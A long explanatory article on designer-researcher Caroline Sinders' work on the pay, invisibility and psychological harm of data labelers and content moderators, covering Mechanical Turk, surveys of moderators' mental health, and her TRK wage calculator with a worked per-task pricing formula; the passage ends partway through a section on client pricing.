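# Caroline Sinders on the Human Costs of Content Moderation and Data Labeling

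## Data labeling, content moderation and how Sinders came to study them

Caroline Sinders is a design researcher and artist who studies online harassment, the design of social media platforms, and machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Much of Sinders' work since 2017 concerns the people who prepare those examples. These workers look at pictures, read text or listen to recordings, and attach the descriptions the software needs. Other workers check what people post on social media and remove what breaks the rules. Companies seldom mention either group when they describe their products, and many of these workers earn very little. Sinders' central claim is that whoever builds a machine-learning system is responsible for these working conditions as well as for what the system does.

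### What the two jobs consist of

Data labeling means attaching categories or descriptions to images, text or sound so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. The Nation's *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence*, an article about Sinders' work, uses the example of a system that has to recognize stop signs. Its developers need many photographs, taken from different angles and in different light, that someone has confirmed show the sign. A labeler looks at each photograph and records whether it shows a stop sign. Each answer is trivial, but the developers may need millions of them.

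Many labelers find such tasks on a crowdwork platform, a website where people or organizations, called clients, post small tasks and set the price for each, and scattered workers complete them online. Sinders' main example is Amazon's Mechanical Turk. According to *“Technically” Responsible*, a 2020 essay by Cade Diehm and Sinders for New Design Congress, senior Amazon managers filed the patent in 2001 and the service opened in 2005. It is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a human player hidden inside. Published counts of its workforce range from 500,000 in Diehm and Sinders' essay, which uses company figures for 2018, to a million or more in The Nation.

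These workers are contractors, so the law treats them as self-employed. Minimum-wage rules usually do not cover them, and they have no employer to provide sick pay or counseling. The platform can also change the terms of their work without their agreement. Diehm and Sinders note that the transcription company Rev quietly cut its freelancers' pay by more than 30 percent in 2019.

Content moderation means reviewing what users post and deciding whether it breaks a platform's rules. Discard Studies' *No insides on the outsides* (2019) is named after a Facebook rule against gore. To apply the rule to a photograph of a car crash, for example, a moderator looks at the injuries, decides whether any "insides" are on the outside, and then either ignores the post or deletes it. Moderators kept running into cases that did not fit their instructions, and Facebook's guidance grew from a single page in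 about 2012 to 50 pages.

Sinders described the pace of this work in a 2018 podcast interview with The Verge, *The history of online harassment before and after Gamergate with Caroline Sinders*. (Gamergate was a mass harassment campaign against women, people of color and other marginalized groups in video games.) Sinders said moderators have under ten seconds to make a decision, often have quotas to meet, and work from a memorized checklist with software that shows them too little context. Ten seconds may be enough to judge the car crash, but in Sinders' own example, a harassment campaign, a message can look harmless to anyone who does not know about the hundreds that arrived with it.

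### Where the jobs overlap and where they differ

A moderator who deletes a picture for gore has also, in effect, labeled it as gore, and engineers can use that decision to train an automated filter. According to Just Tech's summary of *Behind the Screen*, a book about commercial moderation, there are more than 100,000 such moderators, and their duties include training AI systems. Data labelers also contribute to moderation. Zhou's *emotional labour offsetting* shows workers at an outsourcing center in the Philippines whose tasks include labeling data for automated moderation models. A filter for violent images has to be trained on violent images that someone has already sorted. Some data labeling involves images as harmless as stop signs, but labelers who sort violent images do work much like a moderator's, except that they can't take anything down.

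The jobs differ in who employs the worker. A contractor on Mechanical Turk has no employer, while a moderator usually has one, though often it is not the platform. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* describes long chains of subcontractors and gives Meta's use of the firm Sama in Kenya as an example. The distinction is not clean, because outsourcing firms also hire labelers. Diehm and Sinders mention labeling businesses in China, Malaysia and India whose scale reminds them of factory floors.

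Pay seems to depend at least as much on the country as on the job. Prindle Institute (2022) gives $18 an hour as the typical starting wage for moderators in the United States, and describes Sama's moderators in Kenya as among Facebook's lowest-paid workers anywhere. In a survey that the shareholder coalition ICCR cites in *exploitation of data workers*, 52 percent of Mechanical Turk workers reported earning $4.99 an hour or less. The comparison is rough because employers set the $18 wage while workers reported the lower earnings themselves, but that difference alone can't explain so wide a gap.

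The two jobs differ most in what workers are exposed to. Most labelers handle dull material, while moderators see the worst of what people upload. Automation does not prevent this, because the cases left to humans are often the most complex and distressing, according to HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025). A former moderator writing in DAIR's *Imagining a Safer Future for Content Moderators* lists child abuse, executions and suicide among the things that came up daily.

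Some researchers treat labelers and moderators as a single workforce. Noema's *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* includes both in an "army of underpaid gig workers", along with warehouse workers and delivery drivers. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou et al., 2025), which has several co-authors from the African Content Moderators Union, finds that both kinds of work have moved to the Global South, particularly Africa. Grouping them makes sense for pay and bargaining power, but less so for psychological harm, because people who label images of stop signs don't face the same harm as people who label images of beheadings.

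### From harassment research to training data

Sinders came to study content moderation and data labeling through research on online harassment. After training in photography and photojournalism, Sinders took a master's degree at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program and began researching online abuse in about 2013. The main case was Gamergate, for which Sinders interviewed people the campaign had targeted and followed the harassers into their own forums. In *Gamergate, Harassment and Feminist Design with Caroline Sinders*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast, Sinders recalls that harassers coordinated openly on Reddit and attacked on Twitter, which would not accept the planning as evidence because it had happened on another site. A moderator who sees only one post at a time cannot detect this kind of coordination.

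In 2015, Sinders was a design researcher at IBM, working on the language tools of Watson, the company's AI system, and wanted to know where the training data came from and who had correctly sorted its millions of items. Coworkers could not say, and some of them, Sinders told The Nation, did not see why anyone was asking. Sinders's search eventually led to Mechanical Turk and its competitors.

During a later fellowship with BuzzFeed and the arts organization Eyebeam, Sinders read a great deal of violent far-right material and compiled a dictionary of its hate speech, including terms that outsiders would miss. In *Building a Feminist Data Set for a Feminist AI*, an essay for Schloss-Post, Sinders describes realizing that the dictionary could gather enough examples to train a machine-learning system. Sinders had been doing more or less the same work as the people who label data for moderation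 filters. According to the essay, Feminist Data Set began because Sinders, having started a data set of hate, wanted to make something to counteract it.

By late 2017 Sinders was working on the Anti-Harassment Tools Team at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. Sinders told Köerner (2018), in *Caroline Sinders on how talking to people improves your work*, that the foundation had created the post around Sinders' research. One of the team's projects was a tool that compares two users' activity to see whether one is stalking the other. Sinders thought the team could have released the tool in a week or two, but they spent much longer because they showed every step to the community that would use it. Sinders clearly liked this way of working, but later objected, in the Good Robot interview, that Wikimedia depends heavily on volunteer labor to keep its sites safe, which Sinders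 does not consider a feminist principle.

### Feminist Data Set and the toaster

Feminist Data Set is a long-running art and research project that began in October 2017 with a workshop at SPACE Art and Technology in London. In it, Sinders rebuilds each step of machine learning by the standards of intersectional feminism, which considers how gender combines with race, class, disability and other parts of identity. The planned end product is a chatbot.

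Sinders modeled the project on the British designer Thomas Thwaites's attempt to make a toaster from raw materials, when a corner shop sells one for $15 or $20. Thwaites dug up iron ore, smelted it and made plastic for the casing. The misshapen result technically works, although Sinders would not advise cooking with it. The attempt shows how much mining, manufacturing and human effort goes into a thing that most people never think about, and Sinders wanted to show the same for software. In Reimagining the Internet's *Caroline Sinders Wants to Design Online Spaces for Safety*, a podcast interview with Ethan Zuckerman, Sinders explains that every small screw in the toaster raises the questions of who made it and how the builder got it.

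The fullest early statement of the method is Sinders' chapter "Making Critical Ethical Software" in *The Critical Makers Reader*. It divides the work into seven steps:

1. collecting the data
2. structuring the data and training on it
3. creating the data model
4. designing an algorithm to interpret the data
5. asking whether a feminist interpretation needs a new algorithm
6. prototyping the interface
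7. refining

At each step, Sinders asks whether it is feminist, whether it is intersectional, and whether it contains a bias that someone could remove. Each step also has to work, like each part of the toaster. Labeling is part of the second step here, but in the 2020 post that launched the project's labor tools, Sinders lists it as a separate stage.

For the first step Sinders ran workshops. Participants brought in texts, such as *Frankenstein*, Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" and song lyrics, and argued about whether each one belonged and how to label it. Between workshops Sinders checked the collection for gaps. If it held too much work by white or cisgender women, the next call for material went to other writers. In December 2018 a workshop in a queer bookstore added work by queer poets and organizers. Sinders compares this approach to farm-to-table food in Waag's *Artist Caroline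 Sinders on Feminist Data*, and contrasts it with the usual practice of collecting as much data as possible.

In these workshops, the people who supply the data also label it, face to face, and can argue back. This way of labeling is hard to object to, but it produces little data. Cong and Zheng (2021), in *Building a Feminist Dataset*, followed Sinders' guidelines to assemble a small collection of texts about childcare and were struck by the mismatch between the slow method and the volume of data that machine learning needs. They suggested mobilizing a network of people, like the events where groups add missing women to Wikipedia. If those people were volunteers, Sinders' objection to Wikimedia would also apply to this proposal.

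### From fair data to fair work

Sinders writes in the chapter that Amazon created Mechanical Turk to solve its own problem of scale, and that using it had become standard in the field. A project that outgrew its workshops would normally have used it. Sinders asks, "Is the Mechanical Turk system feminist?" and answers no, because the system makes workers compete, discourages them from unionizing, pays them pennies for repetitive tasks and keeps them nameless.

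All of Sinders's other arguments about labor rest on the reasoning behind that answer. If a builder promises to hold every step of machine learning to a standard of fairness, the promise covers labeling, which is done by people. The builder therefore has to find out who they are, what they earn and what they are free to refuse, even if the end result is good. Sinders asked Zuckerman: what if the output is equitable but the process of building it was not?

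If two companies train stop-sign detectors on the same photographs with the same labels, the detectors will perform identically, even if one company paid its labelers enough to live on and the other paid a fraction of that. No test of the software can reveal the difference in pay. By contrast, the usual complaints about biased AI, including the ones that open Sinders' chapter (prison sentencing, face detection, hiring), concern what a system does to the people it judges, and an audit of its outputs can find those faults.

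Sinders sometimes also claims that bad working conditions affect the system itself. Diehm and Sinders write that the political and social factors built into a gig platform help shape whatever its workers train. That may well be right, but it is an empirical claim and would need evidence, for instance that hurried labelers make more mistakes. The argument about process does not depend on it, because the complaint would stand even if badly paid labelers produced flawless labels. A skeptic can reply that only the output matters, but would then have to say the same about a well-made shirt from a sweatshop, and Diehm and Sinders do compare the largest labeling operations to low-cost fashion manufacturing. The reasoning should apply to moderation too, since a platform could keep its pages clean by treating its moderators badly, though Sinders has not developed that argument at similar length.

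The chapter ends with a plan to build, in 2019, an ethical alternative to Mechanical Turk that would treat labelers as authors of the data set. In *Reimagining Data Work*, a study of annotation workshops as feminist practice, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that data workers are collaborators with expertise, though the industry often treats them as interchangeable units.

### The fellowship and the published work

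A 2019 fellowship from the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, allowed Sinders to try. Sinders interviewed more than a dozen workers from Mechanical Turk and two other platforms, CrowdFlower and Fiverr, talked to researchers who study such work, and signed up as a Mechanical Turk worker to see what it was like. The result was Technically Responsible Knowledge (TRK), a wage calculator and an open-source labeling tool. Mozilla Foundation's *TRK Wage Calculator* (2020) credits Diehm with creative direction, Ian Ardouin Fumat with development and the studio Rainbow Unicorn with graphic design.

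Sinders has not published much on this labor. The work is mainly one long essay written with Diehm, the launch post for TRK, some interviews and the tool itself. The chapter and the Schloss-Post essay are earlier statements of method. None of this is a systematic study. In the launch post, Sinders gives the rough number of workers interviewed and the main lesson, but doesn't break down who said what. A dozen or so conversations can show that a problem exists, but hardly how common it is.

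Nearly all of Sinders's work on these subjects concerns labeling. She discusses moderation in a few lines of the essay with Diehm, the short exchange on The Verge's podcast, and a passage about staffing and support in the interview *Conversation with Caroline Sinders* (Hopkinson, 2024). Most of the evidence about how the work affects moderators has to come from other researchers and from moderators themselves.

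## Invisible work and psychological harm

Diehm and Sinders discuss psychological harm in a few sentences of their 2020 New Design Congress essay. They call the labor on crowdwork platforms "completely invisible" and write that gig workers' legal status "ensures a complete lack of medical or psychological support" for people exposed to traumatic situations. They name Amazon, Facebook, Rev and Fiverr as companies that have failed such workers. Sinders does not seem to have devoted a talk or essay to moderators, though Silicon Flatirons' biographical page, *Caroline Sinders*, mentions a visiting fellowship on labor in AI and platforms. Sinders' book *Architectures of Violence* deals with trauma, but HOLO's *Caroline Sinders on Navigating Digital Pain, Trauma, and Harassment* describes it as being about experiencing, researching and archiving harassment. The 2020 argument still deserves a close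 look because researchers have since measured some of what Diehm and Sinders could only assert.

### Three senses of "invisible"

The essay uses the word "invisible" for three complaints. First, public accounts of AI leave the workers out. Diehm and Sinders reproduce Mechanical Turk's 2008 marketing homepage, which gave no picture of its huge workforce. Second, outsiders cannot inspect the work. Companies keep it secret and divide it among people who each see a small piece, so most of what the public knows comes from whistleblowers and journalists. Third, the workers are hidden from one another. They work alone at home, and Mechanical Turk gives them no tool for contacting anyone who does the same tasks.

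Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. For example, a magazine feature can make millions of readers aware that moderators exist without leading to a workplace inspection.

The first two complaints fit moderators well. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 moderators across Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta or TikTok content, and interviewed 15 of them. Some job descriptions mentioned "customer service" or "translation", and many moderators learned what the work was only during training. One former moderator recalled that when a platform's representative visited the office, the project manager would follow the visitor even to the toilet so that no worker could speak to him, which kept the company paying for the moderation from seeing the work properly.

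Moderators are visible to one another, unlike Mechanical Turk workers. Of the 67 people who told Pidoux and colleagues where they worked, 37 worked only on site and three worked fully remotely. But non-disclosure agreements isolate moderators from everyone else. Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025) quotes a Colombian moderator who has nightmares about the material but fears that describing it in therapy would break the agreement.

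This silence may itself be harmful. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators recruited through outsourcing firms in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Those who had told fewer people about their job had more severe depression. But people who feel worse may talk less, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

Companies also hide their identity from workers, which Diehm and Sinders do not discuss. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an investigation of Kenyan labelers on Remotasks who did not know that the platform belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology companies. Labelers who do not know which company is behind their work can hardly complain to it when the images they label give them nightmares.

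### From contractor status to untreated harm

Diehm and Sinders do not set out their argument step by step, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The work is hidden.
2. The workers are contractors, so nobody has to give them medical or psychological support.
3. Some tasks expose them to traumatic material.
4. The resulting harm therefore goes untreated, and nobody counts it.

The legal step of the argument is well supported, at least in Europe. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, explains that EU safety law generally excludes the self-employed, who are responsible for their own health and safety. They also have no guaranteed way to get psychological harm recognized as work-related. A 2024 directive requires platforms to assess the psychological risks of automated monitoring and decision systems, but this duty applies more to the software that manages workers than to the images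 they look at.

The word "ensures" is still too strong, because a platform could pay for counseling without being legally required to. Contractor status also cannot explain what happens to most moderators, since they usually have an employer. Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire mainly reached people who had worked for outsourcing firms such as Sama. Of the 63 respondents, 47 reported a lack of psychological support, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up, and many had contracts of less than a year. Employees in that position may have a right to help but be afraid to ask for it.

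Gauthier and colleagues explain that, under the 2013 edition of the American psychiatric diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to traumatic material through screens at work can count as a cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Symptoms include flashbacks and avoidance of reminders. Some labelers, like moderators, have this kind of exposure. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeler, told AFP (2025) that workers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them so that an AI system could learn to write autopsy reports. Kanyugi said nobody provided mental health support.

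No one knows how many labelers do such work. Gauthier and colleagues compared 19 moderators with 26 labelers and technical support workers in the United States. All the moderators had seen potentially traumatic material at work, but only one of the others had. However, the researchers limited the comparison group to people who did not expect distressing content, so the result doesn't apply to labelers like Kanyugi.

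### How much harm researchers have measured

In 2020 there was little evidence to cite on moderators' mental health. In *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) still had to draw on other occupations that involve trauma to understand moderators' symptoms. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few very recent studies that set out to measure reviewers' mental health.

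Gauthier and colleagues have since done some of the most careful work. In their international survey, 26 percent of moderators scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD and 48.5 percent above the cutoff for depression. In their American study, near Seattle, trained interviewers also assessed each participant in person. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cutoff on the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. The interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the comparison group's. That is a very large difference statistically, but both averages were low, at 4.9 and 0.04 on a scale that runs to 80. Moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, though a ratio based on so few people is imprecise.

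The African figures include both diagnoses and questionnaire scores, and a high score indicates distress but not necessarily a psychiatric disorder. According to Abdelkadir and colleagues, the Guardian reported in December 2024 that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. Their own survey used CORE-10, a questionnaire with ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total of 10 or less is in the non-clinical range, more than 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress, and 25 or more indicates severe distress. In the survey, 55 percent of respondents scored in the top two categories.

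For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) gave the same questionnaire to 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. Most of them worked in Asia.

| Group | People | Average CORE-10 score |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators at the international company | 160 | 10.7 |
| Current TikTok moderators in Africa | 44 | 17.2 |
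| Former TikTok moderators in Africa | 34 | 21.1 |
| Former Meta moderators in Africa | 49 | 25.9 |

Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude that African moderators are much worse off than those elsewhere, but their sample probably exaggerates the gap. They recruited through online groups of moderators, where people with grievances may be overrepresented, and most of their respondents had already left the job, while all of Spence and DeMarco's were still employed. The fairest comparison is between current moderators, among whom the African average is still much higher, by 6.5 points.

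The higher scores of former moderators are harder to interpret. Abdelkadir and colleagues attribute them to lasting trauma, and their interviews support this explanation. One father who had moderated for Meta described flashbacks, a fear of blood and a need to keep away from his partner and child. But moderators in the worst condition may also be the most likely to leave. Unemployment seems to matter too, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not.

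Other evidence comes from testimony. The labor-rights group Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and labelers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). According to Altiorem's summary of the report, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, the interviews took place from August to October 2024, and 42 of the workers were at firms subcontracted by Meta, 24 by ByteDance and 17 by OpenAI. Workers in Colombia and Kenya described having 7 to 12 seconds per case and reviewing 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. Interviewees reported insomnia, hair loss, depression and suicidal thoughts, and one had lost 15 kilos in six to eight months. The interviews show what can happen to people in the job but not how often it happens, because Equidem had no comparison group.

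The same caution applies to the questionnaire by Pidoux and colleagues, in which 54 of 63 people reported high emotional stress. A moderators' union distributed it, 83 percent of the 81 respondents were out of work, and only three had worked exclusively as labelers. The researchers call the study exploratory. Basic data on the industry are also poor. The researchers' map, which places 17 firms in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, lists one firm, Africashore, as having more than three million employees, an implausible figure.

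Nobody can calculate the total number of affected workers from these percentages because the size of the workforce is unknown. EU-OSHA notes that labor surveys have no occupational code for content reviewers and that large platforms are reluctant to disclose how many they use. "Uncounted" was a fair description in 2020. Researchers have since counted symptoms in several samples.

### Why counseling does not settle the matter

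Many moderators do have access to a counselor, so the essay's claim of a "complete lack" is wrong if it is meant to include them. In reply to Equidem, Meta said it requires the companies it works with to provide round-the-clock on-site support from trained practitioners (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). OpenAI said it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them.

Workers describe much weaker support. All 15 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed found their company's wellness program unhelpful. They said that what they told counselors reached their managers. Some counselors knew little about treating trauma, and one asked a moderator to picture the worst image again. Another moderator calculated that two therapists, each working seven hours a day in 20-minute sessions, could see 42 people a day, on a shift of more than 200. Sessions sometimes lasted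 30 minutes, which would reduce the number to 28. According to Altiorem's account of Equidem's interviews, some supervisors threatened workers who took more than an hour and a half of wellbeing breaks a week. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) has called for consistent access to support, including outside break times.

The statistics on counseling are mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the wellbeing service had less secondary trauma, meaning distress absorbed from other people's suffering, but no less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. Still, 61 percent said the service made them feel valued or heard. Half of the 89 people who had moved to moderation from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing, which is evidence against the view that moderation always makes people worse off than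 the jobs they would otherwise have.

Bad working conditions do not seem to explain all of the psychological harm to moderators. The study by Gauthier and colleagues comes close to testing this by comparing well-treated moderators in Seattle with labelers and support staff on similar pay. More than half of the moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, nearly all worked in a team, and 42 percent were direct employees of a major technology company. They still had more severe symptoms than the other workers. Only one moderator had PTSD, however, so good conditions may prevent a great deal of harm.

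Researchers disagree about how much of the harm comes from the content itself. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and the hours a day that moderators spent on such content, but they found more depression among those who thought poorly of their workplace culture. The two studies measured exposure differently. Moderators who are already distressed may also find more of the same material distressing, which would inflate the link in Spence and DeMarco's data.

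Some of the harm to moderators in Africa clearly has causes that better counseling would not fix. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed moderators who had moved abroad for the job and then had to wait for their employer to renew their expired work permits. They could not visit their families, and one said that his heart failed whenever he saw a police officer.

### Volunteers

Volunteers do much of the moderation on Wikipedia and Reddit. Sinders objects to Wikimedia's reliance on them, and told The Good Robot that this objection holds even if things happen in the open, so hidden work cannot be the reason for it. Sinders did not explain further, but the reason is presumably that an organization depends on people's work for its safety without paying them.

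Volunteers suffer some of the same harm. *Online content moderators likely to experience burnout, study suggests* (Hindi, 2023) reports on University of Michigan research that traced volunteers' burnout to conflict with other moderators, lack of time and daily exposure to toxic behavior. Volunteers have also long disputed their lack of pay. Pidoux and colleagues recount that tens of thousands of volunteers ran chatrooms for the internet company AOL in the 1990s, and that a class action over their unpaid labor ended in a $15 million settlement in 2011.

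Volunteers can quit without losing their rent money, and many care about the community they look after, so they are better off than a migrant moderator with an expired permit. But they still don't have a counselor, and the argument from contractor status applies even more strongly to them because they have no contract at all.

### Publicity and automation

These workers are arguably no longer invisible. The Nation's *What's Life Like for the Content Moderator?* traces public awareness to Adrian Chen's 2014 feature in Wired, followed in 2019 by Sarah T. Roberts's book and Casey Newton's reporting for The Verge. Moderators have since sued in several countries. Diehm and Sinders cite Newton's article, so their phrase "completely invisible" was already an exaggeration when they published it. Pidoux and colleagues argue that calling workers invisible can also undermine the workers' own struggle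 for recognition.

Publicity addresses only the public's ignorance of the work. After moderators brought lawsuits in Kenya, Meta moved the work to Ghana, where The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found even worse conditions. The new site was secret until reporters exposed it, and Abdelkadir and colleagues then decided not to recruit Meta's current moderators because the company might be watching those workers closely. As a result, nobody in the survey could speak for the people doing that job now, and outsiders were still shut out twelve years after the Wired feature.

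According to EU-OSHA, the number of human moderators is large and growing, even though more than 90 percent of moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram are automated. This weakens the other objection, that software will soon do the work. Both figures can be true because the volume of posts keeps rising. If a platform automates nine decisions in ten while the number of decisions grows tenfold, its moderators have as much to look at as before. The percentage also gives a decision about spam the same weight as one about a murder.

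Moderators train the software and also have to review its errors, according to UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*. Workers at Sama in Kenya labeled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI to make ChatGPT safer. Zhou argues that companies selling automated moderation play down this labor and the trauma that comes with it.

Automation could still reduce the total harm, since one labeled image may spare many moderators from seeing others like it. The moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed wanted more automation. One said machines should handle some posts with no human involved. Another doubted that AI could ever do everything and wanted a separate queue for the most dangerous material, with few people on it and longer breaks. The moderators were less impressed by a tool that grays out part of an image, because moderators who cannot see the whole image may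 miss violations and lose accuracy.

The benefits will not reach everyone at the same time. Automated moderation covers fewer than 20 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages (Chamisa, 2026, *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*). Human moderators do not reliably fill the gap. Chamisa describes Bereket Tsegay, whose job at TikTok was to moderate videos he did not understand. Until models can reliably judge posts in those languages, people who understand them will have to watch the videos or label enough of them to train a filter.

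## Pay, time and the wage calculator

Sinders' main finding about pay is that crowdwork platforms show clients a price per task but not the time the task takes, so even clients who want to pay fairly often pay too little. In The Nation, Sinders gives the example of a $50 offer to label 1,000 images. If each image takes ten seconds, the job lasts less than three hours and pays $18 an hour. If each takes a minute, it lasts almost 17 hours and pays $3 an hour.

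Prices in cents are hard to judge. The TRK team's own project description, Distributed Design's *TRK*, gives the cost of 1,000 tasks at 4 cents each as $400 instead of $40. Time limits don't help much in working out the hourly wage. In their essay for New Design Congress, Diehm and Sinders quote an Atlantic article about a task that paid 80 cents for reading a restaurant review and answering a survey, with a limit of 45 minutes. A worker would earn $9.60 an hour by finishing in five minutes, but $1.07 by taking all 45.

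Sinders based this finding on three sources. Sinders did about 40 hours of work on Mechanical Turk and timed the tasks, according to the technology site Motherboard. The other two sources were the fellowship interviews with gig workers and other interviews with clients, including artists, lab researchers, startups and employees of large technology companies. In the launch post, Sinders writes that even clients who wanted to be "ethical" struggled to understand pricing on Mechanical Turk.

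We can't tell from this evidence how much of the low pay is accidental. Sinders doesn't report how many clients she interviewed or how far their prices fell short. Clients who agree to discuss fair pay with an artist are probably better-intentioned than most. The 40 hours cover one working week by a single newcomer, who may have been slower than an experienced worker.

### From a living wage to 11 cents

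The wage calculator, which Sinders released in May 2020, has sliders for the number of images, the price per task and the time per task, and calculates what a worker would earn in a day. Sinders explained the reasoning to Zuckerman on Reimagining the Internet. Sinders did not explicitly mention multiplying by eight hours there, so that part of the first step below is a reconstruction. However, the essay with Diehm describes an eight-hour day, and the result matches the figures Sinders gave.

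1. Newspapers recommended a living wage of about $16 an hour for Seattle. Over eight hours, that is $128.
2. Sinders took off five minutes in every hour, a 45-minute lunch and one more break, which left about 6.5 working hours.
3. To earn $128 in 6.5 hours, a worker needs about $19.70 for each of them.
4. At 20 seconds per task, a worker completes 180 tasks an hour.
5. Dividing $19.70 by 180 gives just under 11 cents per task.

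As a formula:

**price per task = (hourly wage × 8 ÷ 6.5) × (seconds per task ÷ 3,600)**

Sinders included breaks because people often say gig work is better than flipping burgers, but McDonald's gives its workers paid breaks. Without breaks, the same task would need to pay only 9 cents.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each task takes 20 seconds. If it takes 40, a worker completes 90 tasks an hour, and at 11 cents per task earns $9.90 per working hour, or about $64 for the day instead of $128. Sinders arrived at 20 seconds partly by practicing, and acknowledged that tired workers take longer. At 20 seconds each, a full day means 1,170 images, which Sinders called "a pretty hard day".

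An example in The Nation provides a check on the reconstruction. The magazine entered 3,200 images at 32 cents and two minutes each, and the calculator gave earnings of less than $63 a day. A worker can label 195 such images in 6.5 hours and earn $62.40. A two-minute task would need to pay about 66 cents to meet the same living wage, so 32 cents is too low even though it is well above 11 cents. The total number of images doesn't affect the daily pay, only how long the job lasts, which in this case is more than 16 working days.

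### Which wage to aim for

Sinders gave Zuckerman the $16 living wage figure, but the launch post puts Washington State's minimum wage at "around $11". Motherboard reports that the calculator warned users when pay fell below that rate. The $11 figure was out of date. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Minimum wage rises in 2020; so do other wage requirements* (2019) gives the state minimum as $13.50 from January 1, 2020. According to HeraldNet, the state rate was $11 in 2017, and Seattle's minimum had reached $15 by late 2019.

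The $16 has since become too low as well. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries lists a minimum of $17.13 for 2026 and $17.73 from January 2027. For Seattle, WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* gives $21.30 in 2026 for employers with 500 or fewer employees. Putting each rate through the same formula gives these prices for a 20-second task:

| Benchmark | Hourly rate | Needed per working hour | Price per task |
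|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage in the launch post | $11.00 | $13.54 | 7.5 cents |
| Washington minimum, 2020 | $13.50 | $16.62 | 9.2 cents |
| Sinders' living wage for Seattle | $16.00 | $19.69 | 10.9 cents |
| Washington minimum, 2026 | $17.13 | $21.08 | 11.7 cents |
| Seattle minimum, 2026 | $21.30 | $26.22 | 14.6 cents |

Sinders' error made the calculator's standard for pay too low, so correcting it strengthens the case that clients underpay. A client who still pays 11 cents for a 20-second task, believing this to be a living wage, would be paying less than Washington's legal minimum wage.

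### What workers earned

The most detailed wage data are now about ten years old. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) analyzed logs of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers, mostly from late 2015 to the end of 2016. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and the mean was a little over $3. Only 4 percent earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Diehm and Sinders cite $2 as the average, which is closer to the median than to the mean.

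The logs came from Crowd Workers, a browser plugin that workers chose to install. Penn Engineering says it calculates the effective hourly rate of tasks, so workers can look for those that pay, for example, at least $5 an hour. These workers could therefore see much of the information that Sinders wants clients to see, but most still earned very little. Knowing which tasks pay badly is of limited use when too few pay well. The most experienced workers may not have used the plugin, though, so the sample could understate earnings.

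Pay also varied widely by type of task. Median pay was $1.13 an hour for transcribing text from images and $10.30 for evaluating videos. Sorting images into categories, the kind of labeling closest to Sinders' examples, belonged to a group of tasks with a median of $8.94, but video evaluation made up most of that group. The $2 figure is for Mechanical Turk as a whole and may not hold for image labeling.

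Part of the problem is unpaid time. Workers in the logs abandoned 13 percent of tasks without submitting them, and those tasks accounted for almost a third of the recorded hours. Some of that time was probably not spent working. The median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds and the mean more than six minutes, which suggests that some people left a task open and walked away.

*Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) measured unpaid time more directly. For a week, a plugin recorded when 100 Mechanical Turk workers were active on task pages and when they were searching for work, checking payments or writing to clients. The median worker earned $3.76 an hour counting only paid work, and $2.83 counting the unpaid activities as well. The researchers left out breaks and time spent reading instructions because scholars disagree about how to classify them, so the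 real gap may be larger.

Toxtli and colleagues say workers spent 33 percent of their time on unpaid labor. If that meant a third of all working time, the median wage of $3.76 would fall to about $2.50. The drop to $2.83 fits better if workers did 20 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour, although medians need not follow this arithmetic exactly.

Sinders' calculation allows for breaks but not for time spent searching for tasks. With 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, a 6.5-hour working day contains less than five hours of paid tasks. At 11 cents per 20-second task, the worker would earn about $97 a day rather than $128. To make up the difference, the client would have to pay almost 15 cents per task.

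### Whether clients underpay by accident

The best independent test of Sinders' claim about clients is *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 52 clients who had posted AI-related tasks, mostly on Mechanical Turk. The researchers asked them how they worked out times and prices. Twelve roughly estimated the time themselves, nine had lab colleagues try the task, and only three ran a pilot with actual workers.

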